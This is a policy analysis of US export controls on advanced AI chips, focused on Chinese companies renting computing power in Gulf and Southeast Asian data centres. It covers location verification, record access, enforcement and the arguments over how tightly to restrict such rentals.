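Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would check where chips are by making the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March and presented it as a measure against smuggling in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The previous week, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

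The March text, as Rehman quotes it, gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Commerce could choose on-site audits, statements from the companies or location signals known as pings.

A ping can show the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Abu Dhabi is about 6,000 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi.

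But a chip in Abu Dhabi still passes the location test when it is rented to a company in Shenzhen. The customer's engineers send their commands over a separate connection, which doesn't affect how quickly the chip responds to the test. Location verification would have correctly shown that the chips INF Tech rented were in Jakarta throughout the rental. Rahman and Tajdari likewise consider geolocation and chip registries insufficient unless a regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

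Location checks could still support the other evidence by helping to confirm that the chips in an operator's records exist and have not left the country. They would be less useful for detecting moves within the country. Dubai is about 130 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a test with a 500-kilometre limit would not detect a neocloud in Abu Dhabi handing its servers to a Chinese company in Dubai.

The industry has disagreed about whether such tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology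 Review report. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's new software requirement makes his account more believable.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require the government to spend about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That averages $2 million a year, which would not pay for many inspectors.

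The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a group of chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that another bill in the group, the AI Overwatch Act, contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. For rentals in the Gulf, that language could matter more than the location requirement.

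### Who holds the records and who can demand them

An operator's records are useful to the US government only if it can obtain them. The table compares three clusters in the UAE.

| Cluster | Who holds the usage records | Who knows the customer | Who can demand the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by an American company such as Microsoft | The American company | The same company | The US government through the parent company; the UAE government locally |
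| Run by an Emirati company such as Core42 | The Emirati company | The same company | The UAE government; the US government mainly through licence terms, other agreements and pressure on chip supplies |
| Run by a neocloud that sells through a Dubai reseller to a Singaporean firm | The neocloud for total use, the reseller for each client's share | The reseller, perhaps only by company name | The UAE government for both suppliers; Singapore's for its own firm |

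The US government has the best access when an American company runs the cluster. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, investigators with a valid order can make providers under US jurisdiction hand over data stored in other countries. Intelligence may be too secret to use in a public case, but it can help BIS decide whom to investigate.

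The US government depends more on cooperation when the operator is Emirati or Saudi. BIS can ask for records that the EAR require the company to keep, but its officers cannot search an office in Riyadh without the Saudi government's consent. Saudi Arabia and the UAE want more American chips, so they have reason to help, though they have less reason if the records would embarrass a state-backed company. American investigators would probably obtain G42's records more easily if it became a US company by April 2027.

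The reseller's cluster is the hardest to investigate because no company has the whole record. An investigator would have to match the neocloud's logs with the reseller's client list and then find the Singaporean firm's Chinese parent. The parent's files are probably in China, where companies legally need official approval to give locally stored data to foreign law enforcement.

### US penalties for a foreign operator

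The strongest US power over a foreign operator is to cut off its supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will consider Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign companies involved in evading the November rule. The licence requirement that comes with a listing can cover replacement servers, spare parts and software updates. The operator's existing chips would keep working, but it would struggle to repair or expand the cluster. BIS can also fine foreign companies, although collecting the fines is difficult if they have no assets in the United States.

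The threat of blacklisting is more believable against a small neocloud with a few thousand chips than against G42 or Humain. Blacklisting G42 would disrupt Stargate UAE, hurt American partners including OpenAI and Nvidia, and damage relations with the UAE, which the United States calls a major defence partner. BIS would probably try a private warning or tighter licence conditions first.

No penalty for remote access alone appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The blacklisting of Megaspeed and Apex in November concerned the possible diversion of chips, and the Super Micro case also concerns hardware. The lack of penalties is weak evidence of how well Gulf operators behave, because remote rentals were generally lawful until November and the 90-day period for existing rentals has not ended.

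Enforcement may also be slow, since Megaspeed was blacklisted about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating it. At that pace, an operator that broke the remote access rule in March 2027 might not face a public penalty until 2029, when its chips would be nearly due for replacement.

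## Deciding how tightly to restrict Chinese rentals

A government can leave Chinese rentals alone, make operators screen and report their customers, cap the computing power a Chinese company may rent, or ban the rentals. The United States mostly left them alone until November 2026 and now has a cap, which operators need a licence to exceed. A Gulf operator may choose a stricter policy.

### The case for leaving rentals alone

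Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers in the US ecosystem, according to Tan, who wrote before the November rule. Software is a large part of what keeps them there, because a team that has tuned its training code for Nvidia's chips must rework and retest it to use Huawei's, whether it rented or bought the Nvidia chips.

Supporters of controls think remote access to US chips helps Chinese developers catch up without making them loyal to those chips. Their loyalty looks weak, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on Nvidia chips abroad and then run them in China, increasingly on domestic chips.

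A rental is also easier to stop than a sale, because an operator in Riyadh can close an account in minutes but nobody can recall a chip already shipped to Shenzhen. Tan describes cloud controls as a measure that Washington could impose quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, so using it early could waste it on a small gain. Cutting off a customer would delay its next model, but the customer would still have any model weights it had already downloaded.

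US intelligence agencies may also learn something from Chinese customers' use of American clouds. Tan says how valuable this intelligence is remains an open question, which Congress should examine before cutting off that access. A Chinese military developer would presumably avoid an American cloud, in the Gulf or elsewhere, so the agencies would learn mostly about commercial work.

Nvidia no longer acts as if it expects to win this argument. In November it told its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business, and Udinmwen quotes the complaint that the limit "will definitely hurt business". After BIS issued the remote access rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

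### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that it is inconsistent to deny a company a chip but let it rent the chip's computing power. Mike Lawler, sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly describes remote access as a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips.

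US policy is inconsistent, however, because BIS may now license sales of Nvidia's H200 to users in China. If BIS lets a company in Shenzhen buy a thousand H200s, it gains little by stopping that company from renting a thousand in Riyadh, where the operator could at least cut off its access. The consistency argument is much stronger for Blackwell chips, because BIS still presumes it will deny licences to sell them to China.

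The military argument holds whatever else BIS allows. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same chips for automated targeting projects. A developer can train a model abroad, download it and adapt it for a weapon at home. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why Washington stopped trying to separate military customers from civilian ones. Under China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", the military is always supposed to have access to the best commercial AI, so controls aimed only at the military do not work well.

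That is a good reason to worry about large general-purpose models, but a weaker reason to refuse a Chinese airline 20 chips for scheduling. A military developer would also hesitate to put secret data on a foreign operator's machines, although it could train a general model there on public data and add the secret data later in China.

Some supporters of restrictions also want to protect American developers. They fear that Chinese companies will use US computing power to match the best US models sooner and more cheaply, and then take customers around the world. The choice is partly between American industries, because a ban that helps OpenAI reduces Nvidia's sales. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the original Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hold back American AI development as well as foreign military work.

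Restriction has support from both parties in Congress. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate's version of the bill, according to Crowell & Moring. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" and said that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If he means that literally, he would presumably want BIS to refuse most of the licences that the rule makes possible.

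Under a ban, operators would no longer have to count TPP or work out whether a customer is training a model or ranking videos, but they would still have to trace who owns the customer, which is the hardest part. A ban would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to rent through shell companies.

### Screening, reporting and a cap

With only screening and reporting, Chinese companies could keep renting while the US government learned who they were. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing any renter whose computing power passes a set threshold. One blacklisted company, the Chinese speech-recognition firm iFlyTek, used cloud providers and other third parties to reach Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

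If CSIS is right about military-civil fusion, though, a rental is not safe just because the customer's name is known. A report that Alibaba has rented 30,000 chips is useful only if someone is prepared to act on it.

Southeast Asian governments have asked for something close to screening. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). In a joint statement, two Singaporean ministries promised to protect legitimate companies' access to advanced chips and "act against those who flout our laws" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They did not promise to enforce other countries' export controls.

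Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had explained its requirements, including those for services to third parties. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that its tenants had re-exported chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse". He demanded shipping manifests, which makes sense for smuggling, but remote rentals don't produce them.

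A cap exempts small customers and targets those who could train a large model. Tan proposed that BIS review only clusters big enough for frontier-scale training. BIS chose a much lower limit, which even INF Tech's modest cluster in Jakarta would exceed.

Split rentals and fine-tuning are some justification for the lower limit, but it also means that more rentals for ordinary business need a licence. For example, a Chinese car maker that rented 400 B200s in Dubai to simulate crashes would need one, even though it wasn't training a frontier model.

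A cap combined with reporting would probably work better than either alone. If operators told BIS about every Chinese customer renting more than, say, 50 chips, BIS could add up rentals that each stay under the cap. But BIS has few staff to read the reports, and Gulf governments may object to their companies' customer lists being sent to Washington.

### Retaliation from Beijing

China has retaliated against a similar measure before. After the United States extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China's Commerce Ministry imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that heavy US tariffs also contributed. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which US defence manufacturers need, so the restrictions were a serious threat. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

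China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both condemned the remote access rule on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying US law to companies in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for talks, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the US and Chinese presidents.

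Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. The next few weeks will be sensitive because the suspension of the 2025 US measure expires in January, shortly before the comment period on the remote access rule closes.

The same facts can also be used to argue for restriction. The United States secured continued supplies of rare earths partly by suspending export controls, so a control can be useful in a negotiation even if Washington later gives it up. Supporters add that Chinese companies would value licensed chip purchases more if they could not rent better chips abroad. China's lukewarm response to the offer of H200s is consistent with this, though Beijing was also pressing its companies to use domestic chips. Because BIS can still license large rentals, Washington still has some of the leverage Tan describes.

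### Whether restrictions help Chinese chipmakers

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter US controls to faster Chinese chip development. Chinese companies have begun running capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training some models on domestic chips. On this view, a developer that loses access to its cluster in Malaysia becomes a Huawei customer and helps fund Huawei's next chip.

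This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. Beijing has its own reasons for pushing companies towards domestic chips and would probably continue even if Washington allowed every rental. Huawei also cannot make enough of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

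Huawei has nevertheless become the largest source of AI computing power inside China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip. Restrictions can therefore move market share to Huawei while giving Chinese developers far less computing power than they lose. For the next year or two, a limit on rentals should slow Chinese developers more than it helps Chinese chipmakers. The longer-term effect is much harder to predict.

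The same shortage makes it difficult for host countries to switch to Chinese chips. Tan reports a concern that the cost of vetting customers will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, and with them Chinese technical standards, but he adds that Chinese suppliers currently have very few chips to export. An operator in Abu Dhabi that gave up Blackwells in protest would struggle to replace them with comparable chips.

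### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers or, apparently, report it to the US government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI's figures for China count chips by owner, so they exclude these rentals.

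ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works from demand instead and estimates that China has the computing power of about 2.8 million H100s. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork. A colleague working independently from the supply of chips reached nearly the same number, although ChinaTalk concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The reported rentals give a rough sense of the offshore share. The largest figure is for ByteDance's biggest joint cluster with the American cloud company Oracle, in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected it to reach the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 B300s by summer 2026, and has reportedly described ByteDance as Oracle's biggest customer. The table counts each Blackwell chip, such as the B300, as 2.3 H100s because it is about 2.3 times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

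| Offshore chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Compared with 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 5,300 | 0.2% |
| Tencent, Osaka and Sydney | Up to 15,000 | Up to 34,500 | Up to 1.2% |
| ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 83,000 | 3% |
| Megaspeed's imports | 136,000 | At least 220,000 | At least 8% |
| ByteDance with Oracle, Southeast Asia (forecast) | 250,000 | 575,000 | 21% |

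These add up to about a third of ChinaTalk's total, but the sum is uncertain. Nearly two-thirds of it is a forecast for one cluster. Some of Megaspeed's chips may have served other customers or gone to China, and some rentals have surely gone unreported.

Even an accurate share would understate how much the best Chinese developers rely on renting, because the offshore clusters provide many of the fastest chips in one place, which companies in China find hardest to assemble. Losing those clusters would therefore hurt the training of new models more than the daily running of existing ones.

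Chinese companies that can't rent chips in the Gulf could buy H200s if the US and Chinese governments both allow it, rent in the United States, use more domestic chips or buy smuggled ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A smuggled chip is worse for Washington than a rented one because no operator can switch it off. Without better enforcement against smuggling, a strict limit on rentals could lose part of its benefit as companies switch to smuggled chips.

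### Whether Chinese demand will move to the Gulf

Chinese demand has moved in response to US rules before. For example, developers shifted training to offshore clusters after April 2025, according to TechSpot. The Gulf might seem to be the next destination, given the new licence requirement for deliveries to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries.

But the change gives large Chinese renters little reason to move, because the cap on rentals applies in Abu Dhabi as well as Malaysia. A company that wants to stay within the law has more reason to look first to the United States, where the rule does not apply.

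Malaysian companies now need licences for new chips, while G42 and the other listed companies in the UAE do not. If licences for Southeast Asia are slow to arrive, capacity will grow faster in the UAE, and customers of every nationality may go there.

American cloud companies will keep growing in Southeast Asia, however. Stan says they are exempt from the new delivery licences if they file monthly reports. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and an easier path for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

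The Chinese work most likely to move is recommender systems and rentals below the cap, since neither needs a licence. The UAE could host both, but operators in Southeast Asia already have the machines, and the sale of thousands of B300s after the rule suggests that some are desperate for customers. A Chinese company looking to rent 300 chips in December 2026 can probably get a better price in Johor than in Abu Dhabi, and it would avoid the risk of Iranian missile strikes.

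A large and open shift to the Gulf looks unlikely in 2027 unless BIS grants licences for it. The only published sign of interest, the talks about Rubin chips, predates the rule. A hidden shift through resellers is harder to rule out, because the region will soon have much more capacity to fill.

### What Gulf governments gain or lose

The money from a small Chinese rental is trivial for a Gulf state. At Datasection's rough price of $3.10 per chip per hour, 333 B200s rented all year would bring in about $9 million. A customer renting a cluster the size of ByteDance's planned Malaysian one would pay nearly $1 billion a year, but the host would need a licence.

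The potential loss is much larger. The Nvidia chips that Humain wants but has no known approval for would cost about $24 billion at the roughly $43,000 each that Indosat paid. A scandal could keep Humain from getting licences for the ones meant for Saudi Arabia. The UAE could lose its favoured status.

According to Hancock, Gulf governments were more immediately worried in November that Washington might approve fewer chips after the Megaspeed scandal, which led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. A scandal over a Chinese tenant in Riyadh would add to that worry. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals should survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

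Gulf officials seem to have said nothing in public about Chinese rentals. Their known statements, such as the reported promise to make G42 American, are about related matters. The UAE's Minister of State for AI has said the country is expanding in a measured way and not "blindly" building ahead of demand. If that is true, Emirati operators will have fewer idle chips and less need for Chinese customers.

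Gulf states also have a relationship with China to protect. According to The Week, Chinese companies have built data centres, supplied telecoms networks and sold AI governance tools in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, which gives China considerable leverage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policies that assume governments will readily give up sovereignty for US technology.

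On chips, the UAE's record fits the American assumption better than Rhodium's criticism, since G42 gave up its Chinese stakes and Huawei equipment. But the Chinese infrastructure elsewhere in the Gulf still operates, and Just Security saw no visible Emirati concession on relations with China in exchange for the July rule. The UAE has so far refused China the chips and kept the rest of the relationship. Gulf companies can also get much of what Chinese AI offers without hosting Chinese tenants, by downloading open Chinese models and running them on their own Nvidia hardware.

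For an operator such as Core42 or Humain, a few million dollars a year from a small Chinese customer is therefore hardly worth risking its chip supply, even when the rental is legal. A customer worth $1 billion a year might justify that risk, but the operator would do best to apply to BIS before ordering the chips and disclose the customer's ownership and purpose in the application.
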